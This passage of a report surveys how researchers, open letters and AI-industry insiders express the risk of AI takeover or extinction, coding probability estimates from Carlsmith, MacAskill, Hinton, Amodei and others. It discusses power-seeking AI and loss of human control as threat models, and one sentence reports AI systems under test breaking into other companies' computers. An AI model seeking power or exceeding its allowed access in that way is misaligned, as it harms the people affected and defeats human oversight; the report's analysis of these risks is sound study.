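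Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking AI, such as those caused by people misusing AI that follows instructions. It is therefore a lower bound on his own probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, but not on the actual danger, because his numbers for the premises could be too high.

He also warned that dividing a forecast into steps can bias it. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the time premise 5 applies, AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and any safeguards have failed. Someone who pictures today's world instead will probably set the probability too low.

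The number of premises also biases the result. Most people hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each additional premise lowers the final estimate. A cautious writer who never goes above 90% can get no more than 53% from six premises and 28% from twelve. But Carlsmith noted that an argument with fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

To test for this, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He also restated it as a series of ways in which things could turn out well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agreement is weak evidence, because he had tried to make the versions consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in the six original steps.

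Carlsmith did not claim much precision for his 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He generally distrusted detailed stories about the future. He also noted that most of the friends and colleagues he discussed AI with already worried about it. He published the numbers anyway because he thought they would convey his view and support productive disagreement better than a phrase such as "significant risk". He cited Ord on the drawbacks of leaving such risks vague.

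In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to over 10%. He didn't give new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed. To reach 10% by changing only one premise, he would have had to raise premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to about 78%, because setting any other premise to 100% leaves the total below 8%. Smaller increases in the first five premises, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would also give 10% with the sixth unchanged. Someone who thinks alignment has become much harder could therefore reach the same figure as someone who is slightly more worried about everything. The new figure counts as a numerical bound, whereas the original counts as an own estimate.

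### MacAskill and the later use of Carlsmith's method

In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, put the probability of takeover by misaligned AI this century at around 3%, just below the bottom of Ord's range. In the same note, he put the probability of economic stagnation at 35% and attributed most of the risk we face to a hot or cold war between great powers.

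In the main text, MacAskill argued that an AI takeover need not cause extinction and that AI agents would continue civilisation, though he left open how good that civilisation would be. This report includes the book because losing control of the future to AI disempowers people, even if what follows has some value. Some readers may doubt that such an outcome is a catastrophe. The report tags the 3% as "comparable".

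One critic of the book thought 3% far too low and used Carlsmith's premises to explain why. After moving the deadline to 2100, the critic gave the six premises 80%, 85%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to about 35%. The critic differs most from Carlsmith on premises 3 and 5, and changing only those two raises Carlsmith's 5% to 19%.

The forecasting group Samotsvety also discussed Carlsmith's report. Nearly all the members who took part seemed to put the probability of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5% or more. The group later published a combined forecast of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before APS systems. Reviewers and forecasters needed a common set of steps to argue about, and they used Carlsmith's definitions and premises.

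Other writers still started from a single overall figure. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (August 2022), McAleese asked whether people should want superintelligence sooner or later. He thought Ord's 10% for the century was reasonable, but noted that it assumed a serious effort to make AI safe. He thought the risk could be 90% or more without that effort. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022, when researchers had done only a little of the safety work, would carry a risk between those two figures, and chose 50%.

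McAleese then supposed that about fifty years of research would bring the risk close to zero, reducing it by roughly one percentage point a year. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001 percentage points of existential risk a year, so if they were the only other danger, delaying superintelligence by another year would clearly be worthwhile. The case for delay is less clear when dangers such as engineered diseases are included, because a safe superintelligence might help to prevent them. McAleese called his estimates very uncertain but thought the right order of magnitude was enough for the comparison. Too few scholars have cited the report for it to enter the count, but it shows that explicit probabilities make it possible to weigh risks against each other in a way that a verbal warning does not.

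McAleese put the 18% from Müller and Bostrom beside Ord's 10% in a small table, without the conditions attached to each. The 18% is a survey figure that assumes human-level AI exists and sets no deadline for catastrophe. Ord's 10% covers a hundred years and includes the chance that such AI never arrives. Someone could accept both figures by giving human-level AI a 56% chance of arriving in time for any catastrophe to fall within the century (0.18 × 0.56 ≈ 0.10).

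*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* reviews work in the field and finds that every method has advantages and disadvantages and that none is best for all purposes. It recommends wider use of structured ways of questioning experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. It also finds that people who study existential risk often repeat claims from poor applications of these methods even when sounder estimates exist.

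Some recent researchers, such as those behind *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, have chosen not to give a figure at all.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares open their book with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Neither that statement nor their own claim that everyone will die includes a probability.

The numbers are on the book's website, where *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes eleven prominent researchers and executives who signed the statement. Nine of them give a probability. Several of the figures were given in answer to an interviewer's question, and they refer to different events, such as human extinction, most people dying and things turning out "catastrophic". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Russell give no figure. In 2025 Russell still described the risk in words, though he said the heads of AI companies believe that whoever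 wins their race has "a significant probability" of causing human extinction.

A footnote on the same page explains what Yudkowsky and Soares dislike about p(doom). They regard a single number as defeatist because it combines the danger with a guess about how society will respond. They would prefer a separate probability for each possible response. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance of catastrophe whatever governments do. Another thinks the chance is 99% if companies carry on, but only 4% if governments stop them, and gives governments a 20% chance of acting:

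0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.80

Both would answer 80% if asked for their p(doom), but only the second has a strong reason to campaign for a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that if most people with high estimates think like the second person, but everyone assumes they think like the first, the public will give up on preventing an avoidable disaster.

They also complain that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures like baseball cards and forget what the figures mean. They write that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI.

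Soares gave his own probability in his review of Carlsmith's report. The book's conditional title is also consistent with the objection in the footnote.

On the website, If Anyone Builds It corrects a comment by Hinton that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of the danger, calling that "an insane degree of confidence". Taken literally, the correction puts Yudkowsky's probability below 99.999%. This report does not count it as a numerical bound, because it only corrects someone else's description and excludes almost no probabilities. A stricter coder could reasonably include it.

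The book's category also depends on whether its website counts as part of it. On its own, the book is classed as a certainty in words. With the website included, it is classed as a borrowed estimate, because the website gives the experts' figures and borrowed estimates come earlier in the list of categories. Either way, it does not count among the works whose authors state their own probability.

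## Open letters and joint statements

None of the nine joint warnings in the table below gives a probability of catastrophe. They use "might", "could", "potential" or simply "risk". The table also lists three well-known statements that don't meet the inclusion rules, and these give no probability either.

A joint statement usually appears on a web page with comments from signatories and links to background material. The coding covers only the organisers' text above the signatures, including any preamble, because signing a statement does not mean endorsing other signatories' comments or the organisers' press release. "Verbal" in the last column means "verbal probability only".

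| Date | Statement | Organiser | Signatories | Words for the risk | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek | The four authors | 4 | "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks" | Verbal, extinction |
| January 2015 | Letter on research priorities | Future of Life Institute | Over 8,000 | "avoiding potential pitfalls" | Fails the rules |
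| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute | Over 1,000 | "especially catastrophic or existential risks" | Verbal, comparable |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | Over 1,100 at launch | "Should we risk loss of control of our civilisation?" | Verbal, comparable |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI risk | Center for AI Safety | Over 350 at launch | "the risk of extinction from AI" | Verbal, extinction |
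| October 2023 | Academics' letter before the London summit | The authors | About two dozen | "may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI" | Verbal, extinction |
| June 2024 | A Right to Warn | AI company employees | 13 | "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction" | Verbal, extinction |
| September 2024 | Scientists' call for safeguards | International Dialogues on AI Safety | About 15 | "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" | Verbal, comparable |
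| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | French Center for AI Safety and partners | Over 200 | "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control" | Fails the rules |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | 134,015 | "even potential human extinction" | Verbal, extinction |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | AI company employees | 1,171 | "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" | Fails the rules |
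| September 2026 | Letter from fellows of the Royal Society | The mathematicians who signed | 42, then almost 200 | "implications of this for humanity and civilisation" | Verbal, comparable (provisional) |

Nine texts is a small sample. If each had an independent 28% chance of containing a probability, the chance that all nine lacked one would still be about 5%. The texts are also not independent, since the Future of Life Institute organised three of them and Stuart Russell wrote or signed at least four. The next letter could well state a probability, especially if different people organise it.

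### From the first letters to the call for a pause

Stephen Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published their article in *The Independent*. It had four signatories, far short of 100, so it counts as prominent only because of its news coverage. They warned that the creation of AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", but did not estimate how likely people were to learn that.

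The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped to found, published a letter the following January calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The closest the letter comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls", which could mean anything from unemployment to extinction. It is often remembered as a warning, partly because Hawking and Elon Musk signed it. A longer document attached to the letter discussed the possibility of losing control of superintelligent machines, but the signatories signed only the letter, so the attachment does not make it an extinction warning.

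The institute's Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 came closer to requiring a probability, but they don't state one. One of the 23 principles is that people should plan for AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", which can't be calculated without a probability. Leaving the probability out made the principles easy to sign, because someone who thinks it is close to zero can accept this principle and conclude that the danger deserves very little effort. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an overview of such statements, notes that the signatories included sceptics about existential risk such as Yann LeCun.

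In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,100 people, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it.

The letter opens with the claim that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". "Profound" describes how bad the outcome would be without indicating its likelihood. Four questions follow, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, non-human minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and loss of control of civilisation. The letter is included in the count because of the last two, since losing control of civilisation would mean losing control of humanity's future. "Profound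 risks" alone would have been too vague to include. Although the warnings are phrased as questions, the signatories plainly expected readers to answer no.

The letter's notes list the research behind it, including *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The last of these contains Carlsmith's estimate, but the letter does not repeat it, so the estimate does not count as borrowed.

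Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) states that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent". It also admits that the letter leaked early and that some people maliciously added others' names. These are good reasons to treat the institute's background pages separately from the letter. Signatories may disagree with parts of the letter itself, so readers can't assume that they accept a figure on another page.

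### How 22 words became the 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety published its statement two months later. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, later told Canadian parliamentarians that he had initiated it. He testified that human extinction from AI had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it.

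The stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* fits that account. According to its preamble, people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement should help to "open up discussion". The organisers also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously. A concern is common knowledge only if each person who holds it also knows that the others share it. A public list of names provides that, whether or not the signatories agree on a probability.

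Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the organisers first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The text then reached the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed their worries only in private. He thought even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

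More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the time it was released. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each name by email or personal contact, which avoided the pause letter's problem with false signatures. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Russell and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, also signed, as did AI professors from Chinese universities. Signatories from outside the field included Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The center noted in its press release that no leaders from Meta had signed. LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, was the most prominent absentee.

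Hendrycks told Roose that the center kept the statement short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about specific risks or how to prevent them. He said it had avoided proposing dozens of possible remedies because a long list "dilutes the message". Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) also says the statement was only 22 words long because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

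Roose noted that few people from the leading laboratories signed the pause letter, which demanded a halt to the laboratories' main activity. Three chief executives signed the center's one-sentence statement, which made no specific demand. A probability would have given them one more thing to disagree about. But Hendrycks's explanation concerned risks and remedies, and he did not mention considering a number and dropping it. His account therefore explains why the statement is short better than why it contains no probability.

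The brevity annoyed some readers. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI who knew and respected many of the signatories complained that they had given "no tangible scenario" for how extinction might occur. Of the dangers on the center's website, he thought only the use of AI in weapons had an obvious connection to extinction, and even that needed explaining. He asked for a mechanism rather than a probability, although it would be hard to estimate a probability without some idea of the mechanism.

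### What the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war implies

The 2023 statement compares priorities, which depend on more than probability. A government may reasonably rank an unlikely disaster alongside a likely one because the unlikely one would be much worse, or because hardly anyone is working to prevent it.

A calculation of expected deaths shows how far apart the probabilities can be. Suppose a signatory sees an even chance that a pandemic will kill 20 million people in the coming decades. The expected loss is 10 million deaths. Extinction would kill a little over eight billion people, so the expected losses are equal if

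P(extinction) × 8 billion = 10 million

P(extinction) = 0.00125

That is one in 800. This signatory could call the two dangers equal priorities while thinking the pandemic 400 times as likely. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent could rank the two dangers equally even if they thought extinction was much less likely than that.

Other signatories may have compared extinction from AI with extinction from nuclear war or disease. Someone with Toby Ord's estimates would think AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. That person could also sign, because "alongside" does not imply that the risks are equal.

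The sentence rules out some very low probabilities. At one in a billion, the expected loss among people now alive would be about eight deaths, which almost nobody would call a global priority. Signing therefore suggests that a person considers the probability more than negligible. But the threshold for "negligible" depends on how much weight that person gives to future generations and on what else they think deserves attention, so the coder cannot infer a numerical bound.

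Some readers took the comparison as a claim about likelihood. The center's press release had the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which could refer to the size of the disaster or its probability. Roose wrote that the signatories wanted AI considered a societal risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. Vice went further in *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, writing that AI had "as much of a possibility to cause extinction as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement contains no such claim. On Ord's figures, an existential catastrophe is about ten times as likely from nuclear war as from natural pandemics, so the probability from AI could not match both.

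The choice of comparisons may have had little to do with probability. When the center announced *Statement on AI Extinction* on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, readers discussed why it left out climate change. One was surprised by the omission because the world puts serious effort into climate change but neglects pandemics and nuclear weapons. Others thought the omission wise, arguing that climate change is gradual and involves far more actors, and that in the United States the comparison would draw attacks from both left and right. Someone suggested the ozone layer as a comparison, and another reader objected that it would make the problem look trivially easy to solve. These readers were guessing at the drafters' reasons, but they argued about politics and solutions and hardly at all about which danger was as likely as the one from AI.

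### Extinction at the end of a list

After May 2023, organisers went back to longer texts, which often listed extinction last among several harms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn* to ask AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. Its list of dangers began with the entrenchment of existing inequalities, continued with manipulation and misinformation, and ended with a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". "Potentially" indicates that extinction is possible, and Sherman Kent thought writers should not use "possible" to express a degree of probability.

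The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the same construction. Its preamble lists concerns "ranging from human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to national security risks and "even potential human extinction". The word "even" marks extinction as the most extreme concern. It may also suggest that extinction is the least likely, but the preamble gives no way to tell. Someone who thinks economic obsolescence is almost certain could accept the list whether they think extinction is also almost certain or only a remote possibility.

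The statement below the preamble calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. It does not mention any danger, so whether it counts as a warning depends on the preamble. The coding includes it because the organisers put the preamble directly above the sentence that people signed and presented that sentence as a response to the preamble's concerns. A coder who left preambles out would count eight joint warnings instead of nine, and would still find no probabilities.

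This report counts the statement as one document, though its number of signatures grew quickly. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reported signatures from more than 850 public figures, and The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found 32,214 signatures in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The Future of Life Institute now lists 134,015.

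Mowshowitz also relayed why Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had signed. Soares would have written a different statement, but did not want a small difference to keep him from supporting this one. The statement's phrase "potential human extinction" is much weaker than the claim in his book's title. A signature on a verbal warning is therefore poor evidence of how likely the signatory thinks the outcome is.

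Two letters from groups of senior scientists were more specific about how disaster might happen. In October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI in London, Hinton, Bengio and other academics warned that "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI", as quoted in The Next Web's *'We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,' warn top academics* (2023). The word "irreversibly" makes explicit the permanence that the pause letter had left readers to infer, and the text goes on to name extinction as a possible result. The academics described the danger only in words, though they did use a number when they called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

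In September 2024, three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and about a dozen other scientists warned in a letter that loss of human control or malicious use of AI "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" (Fortune, 2024). Because the letter uses one "could" for both causes, a reader can't tell which the scientists considered more likely. The letter is tagged "comparable" because the catastrophe would affect everyone and one of its two causes is a loss of human control.

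### Statements that stop at the loss of control

Two recent statements warn of losing control of AI but do not describe humanity losing control of its future, so they do not meet the inclusion rules.

More than 200 scientists and politicians, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* summarised the listed harms as ranging from mass unemployment to engineered pandemics and widespread human rights abuses. According to the call, many experts believe meaningful human control will become "increasingly difficult". The signatories do not claim that control will become impossible, or that any of the listed harms would be permanent or would end civilisation.

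*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the more surprising exclusion. It began with 1,134 signatories from the leading AI companies (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and now has 1,171. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI research, so that slowing down would be possible later. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

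The employees who signed the statement warn of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. The statement does not describe what uncontrolled systems would do, and it never mentions extinction. Two employees who both put the chance of such an acceleration at 50% could therefore sign it even if one put the chance of extinction at 1% and the other at 50%.

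Some of the comments below the statement are much blunter. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to build AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote of avoiding "catastrophic harms". But according to the page, all 76 comments are personal, so they cannot qualify the joint text for the count. A reader who thinks that losing control of the most capable AI systems amounts to losing control of the future could reasonably include both this statement and the call for red lines, which would make eleven joint warnings without a probability. Leaving them out makes warnings with numbers look slightly more common in the overall count.

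In July 2023, more than 1,370 people, including business founders and academics, signed a letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'". According to Fortune (2023), they wrote that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity". The table omits the letter because it is not a warning. The quoted statement is categorical, unlike the vague warnings, but it doesn't include a probability either.

### The mathematicians' letter

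Forty-two mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, on 16 September 2026. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* begins with their "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its implications for "humanity and civilisation". The signatories added that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies.

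Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, wrote that people often dismissed talk of existential risk as hype from AI companies or as an attempt by those companies to protect their interests. Green argued that mathematicians could see for themselves how fast AI was advancing and should say so loudly. The mathematician Terence Tao published Green's post on his blog and supported the letter, but could not sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

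The 42 fellows alone would not reach the 100-signature threshold, but the organisers also posted *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), a version that other mathematicians could sign. It had brought the total to almost 200 by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026).

Kovalenko (2026), in the Ukrainian-language *Mathematicians Speak of an Extraordinary Threat from AI*, gives a fuller account of the argument. The mathematicians pointed to an OpenAI model's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They believed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic already match leading mathematicians in many branches of the subject, and that there is a significant probability that AI will surpass humans fairly soon. They argued that if AI can advance so quickly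 in mathematics, people should take seriously the risks in areas such as cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and biological agents. They wanted the Royal Society to acknowledge an emergency publicly and to use its authority with the government and the media, but they did not propose a moratorium or a detailed plan for regulation.

The "significant probability" is of AI overtaking people, so it would not count as a probability of catastrophe even if the mathematicians had given a number.

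The letter counts as a warning because the mathematicians say the future of humanity and civilisation is at stake, and because Green introduced it as a letter about existential risk. The entry is provisional because it is based on the letter's opening and published accounts of the rest. If the rest of the letter contains a probability of catastrophe, it would be the first joint warning in the table to include one.

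The letter is easy to confuse with another from the same month, in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal complained of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The count excludes that declaration because it concerns damage to mathematics.

### Numbers printed near the statements

Organisers who left probabilities out of their statements often used other numbers to promote them. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. The page for the Statement on Superintelligence cited a survey in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and 5% supported developing it without regulation. These figures measure how many people hold an opinion, not how likely they think extinction is.

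Individuals also used stronger words than the texts they had signed or organised. Hendrycks said in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that AI poses "serious risks of human extinction", but the center's sentence does not use the word "serious". In a comment on the Statement on Superintelligence, Russell wrote that the technology, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction". He attributed the judgement to the developers and used their reputation to support his case, much as a writer does when citing someone else's estimate. Some of those developers had published figures by then, but Russell did not quote one.

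## Individuals speaking for themselves: interviews, posts, essays and testimony

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which gives no probability, but all three have given probabilities when speaking for themselves. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis also signed, and their best-known warnings contain no number.

The table lists sixteen well-known statements made before September 2026 by these five people and by Elon Musk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. It is a sample, since several of them have given hundreds of interviews. "Yes" in the fourth column means the speaker was answering questions.

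| Date | Speaker and occasion | Figure or wording | Answering questions? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Musk, talk at MIT | "our biggest existential threat" | Yes | Verbal |
| February 2015 | Altman, blog post | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | No | Verbal |
| March 2023 | Hinton, CBS | "not inconceivable" | Yes | Explicit refusal |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky, essay in *Time* | "literally everyone on Earth will die" is the "most likely result" | No | Verbal |
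| April 2023 | Christiano, forum post | 22% for an AI takeover | No | Own estimate |
| July 2023 | Bengio, Australia's ABC | About 20% | Yes | Own estimate |
| September 2023 | Musk, to reporters | "above zero" | Yes | Verbal |
| October 2023 | Amodei, podcast | 10% to 25% | Yes | Own estimate |
| March 2024 | Musk, Abundance Summit | 10% or 20% | Yes | Own estimate |
| April 2024 | Hinton, question session | More than 50% | Yes | Numerical bound |
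| December 2024 | Hinton, Nobel banquet speech | "no idea whether we can stay in control" | No | Verbal |
| December 2024 | Hinton, BBC radio | 10% to 20% within 30 years | Yes | Own estimate |
| July 2025 | Hassabis, podcast | "definitely non-zero" | Yes | Explicit refusal |
| September 2025 | Amodei, Axios event | 25% | Yes | Own estimate |
| October 2025 | Bengio, *Wall Street Journal* | Even 1% would be unacceptable | Yes | Verbal |
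| January 2026 | Amodei, essay | "our odds are good" if people act decisively | No | Verbal (provisional) |

Seven of the sixteen statements contain the speaker's own number, and six of those were answers to questions. Of the five texts prepared in advance, only Christiano's contains one. The sample probably exaggerates how often interviews produce numbers, because people remember the interviews that did.

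### How individuals' answers changed

When CBS asked Hinton in March 2023 about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable" and added, "That's all I'll say." He soon began giving numbers. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, records him giving 10% within 20 years and, in April 2024, more than 50%. Hinton said the higher figure was his own impression. He usually quotes 10% to 20% because many people whose opinions he respects think the danger is smaller.

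Hinton's figure above 50% is what he would believe if he ignored his colleagues' opinions, while his 10% to 20% takes them into account. If a degree of belief should reflect everything a person knows, including what well-informed colleagues think, the 10% to 20% is his probability. The coding includes both figures because he stated both as his own.

His estimates also have different horizons. An estimate of p over n years can be turned into an average yearly risk:

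yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Hinton's estimate of 10% over 20 years is about 0.5% a year. His estimate of 10 to 20% over 30 years is between 0.35% and 0.74% a year, so the two estimates agree. These conversions assume that the danger is the same every year, which Hinton has never claimed, but they are a reasonable way to compare figures with different deadlines.

Musk warned about AI for years before he gave a number. In 2014 he called it probably the biggest existential threat, and in 2023 he said the chance of it killing everyone was above zero, though low. In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10% or 20%. That counts as his own estimate because he adopted Hinton's figure.

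In July 2023, Bengio told Australia's ABC that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. By October 2025 he was instead arguing that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. The 1% is a limit on tolerable risk, so someone who puts the danger at 2% could make the same argument as someone who puts it at 90%. In May 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning with a ten-year horizon but no probability. This repeats the earlier warning, so it does not add to the count.

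Amodei gave both of his figures in answer to questions. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilisation" at 10% to 25%, which he said included people misusing AI as well as AI going wrong by itself. At the Axios event two years later, according to Windows Central, the interviewer Jim VandeHei asked him for the probability that AI would end in disaster, and he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". This doesn't necessarily mean he had become more worried, because 25% was already the top of his earlier range and the two descriptions may not cover the same outcomes.

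Altman has given some of the industry's starkest verbal warnings. In January 2023, he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In July 2026, after AI systems under test had broken into other companies' computers, he said on a podcast that development might need to slow. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that early that September he and other OpenAI leaders described AI as entering a scary and uncontrollable phase. None of these statements includes a probability, and neither does his 2015 blog post.

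Yudkowsky's warnings are close to certain but usually not numerical. In *AGI Ruin*, a forum essay of June 2022, he wrote that he considered it too difficult to obtain "a significant chance of there being any survivors". He also said he would accept a powerful AI that could do what was needed with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. That percentage is a limit on the risk he would accept, not a forecast, and he thought existing methods could not come anywhere near meeting it.

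Other people have supplied a figure for Yudkowsky. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* that Yudkowsky "seems to think >90%". Alexander inferred this figure, so it doesn't count as Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, also makes a conditional claim without a number, describing extinction as "the default" unless governments stop AI development. Pessimism alone doesn't explain the lack of a figure, since Roman Yampolskiy, another very pessimistic researcher, has put the chance of extinction at 99.99%, according to Scribner.

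### Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training AI models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability anywhere in the thread.

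The sentence is also about other people's beliefs, as Coxon had heard them from colleagues. He said that many executives speak carefully to the press but admit in private that they are afraid. He did make his own comparison, writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". "Danger" could mean either probability or the size of the disaster. If it means probability, he ranked AI above nuclear weapons without saying how likely either is to kill everyone.

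Hubinger replied 83 minutes after that post, going by the times on the copies in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, but he gave a numerical probability only as his own view, saying that he "personally" thinks the chance is above 10% within the next decade.

NDTV quotes Hubinger as later saying that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Nearly all of his 10% must therefore come from futures in which that happens by 2036. He did not say how likely he thinks that is. If he gives it a 60% chance, he must put the chance of extinction once it happens at roughly 17% or more (0.10 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.17). If he thinks it is certain, the chance of extinction need only be 10%.

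Marks joined in the same evening, also in a personal capacity. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years" and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He did not say how worried employees were at any level of seniority.

Zeteo collected posts from other insiders over the next two days. Anna Wang of Anthropic said Coxon's view was common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Neither gave a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, replying to Hubinger, wrote that he didn't know his probabilities "on literal extinction" but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. Of these six insiders, counting Coxon, only Hubinger stated a probability of extinction, yet within a day his figure was being treated as the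 opinion of the whole industry.

Drake Thomas of Anthropic used a percentage when he said he would give up his shares in the company for a 1% higher chance that people "make it out of this situation alive". That is a change in probability, and a person could say it whether they put extinction at 2% or 90%. The reduction of 0.1% that Gowers used in his calculation of lives saved is also a change in probability. Gowers wrote that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety that autumn because he did not really know how worried he ought to be.

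Coxon gave interviews over the next three days. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called the word doom "kind of silly" and said that serious leaders in the industry were on record as expecting "the potential for human extinction". *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) paraphrases him as telling Cooper on CNN that the human species might not be here in five years. In both interviews, he repeated the warning from his post without adding a probability.

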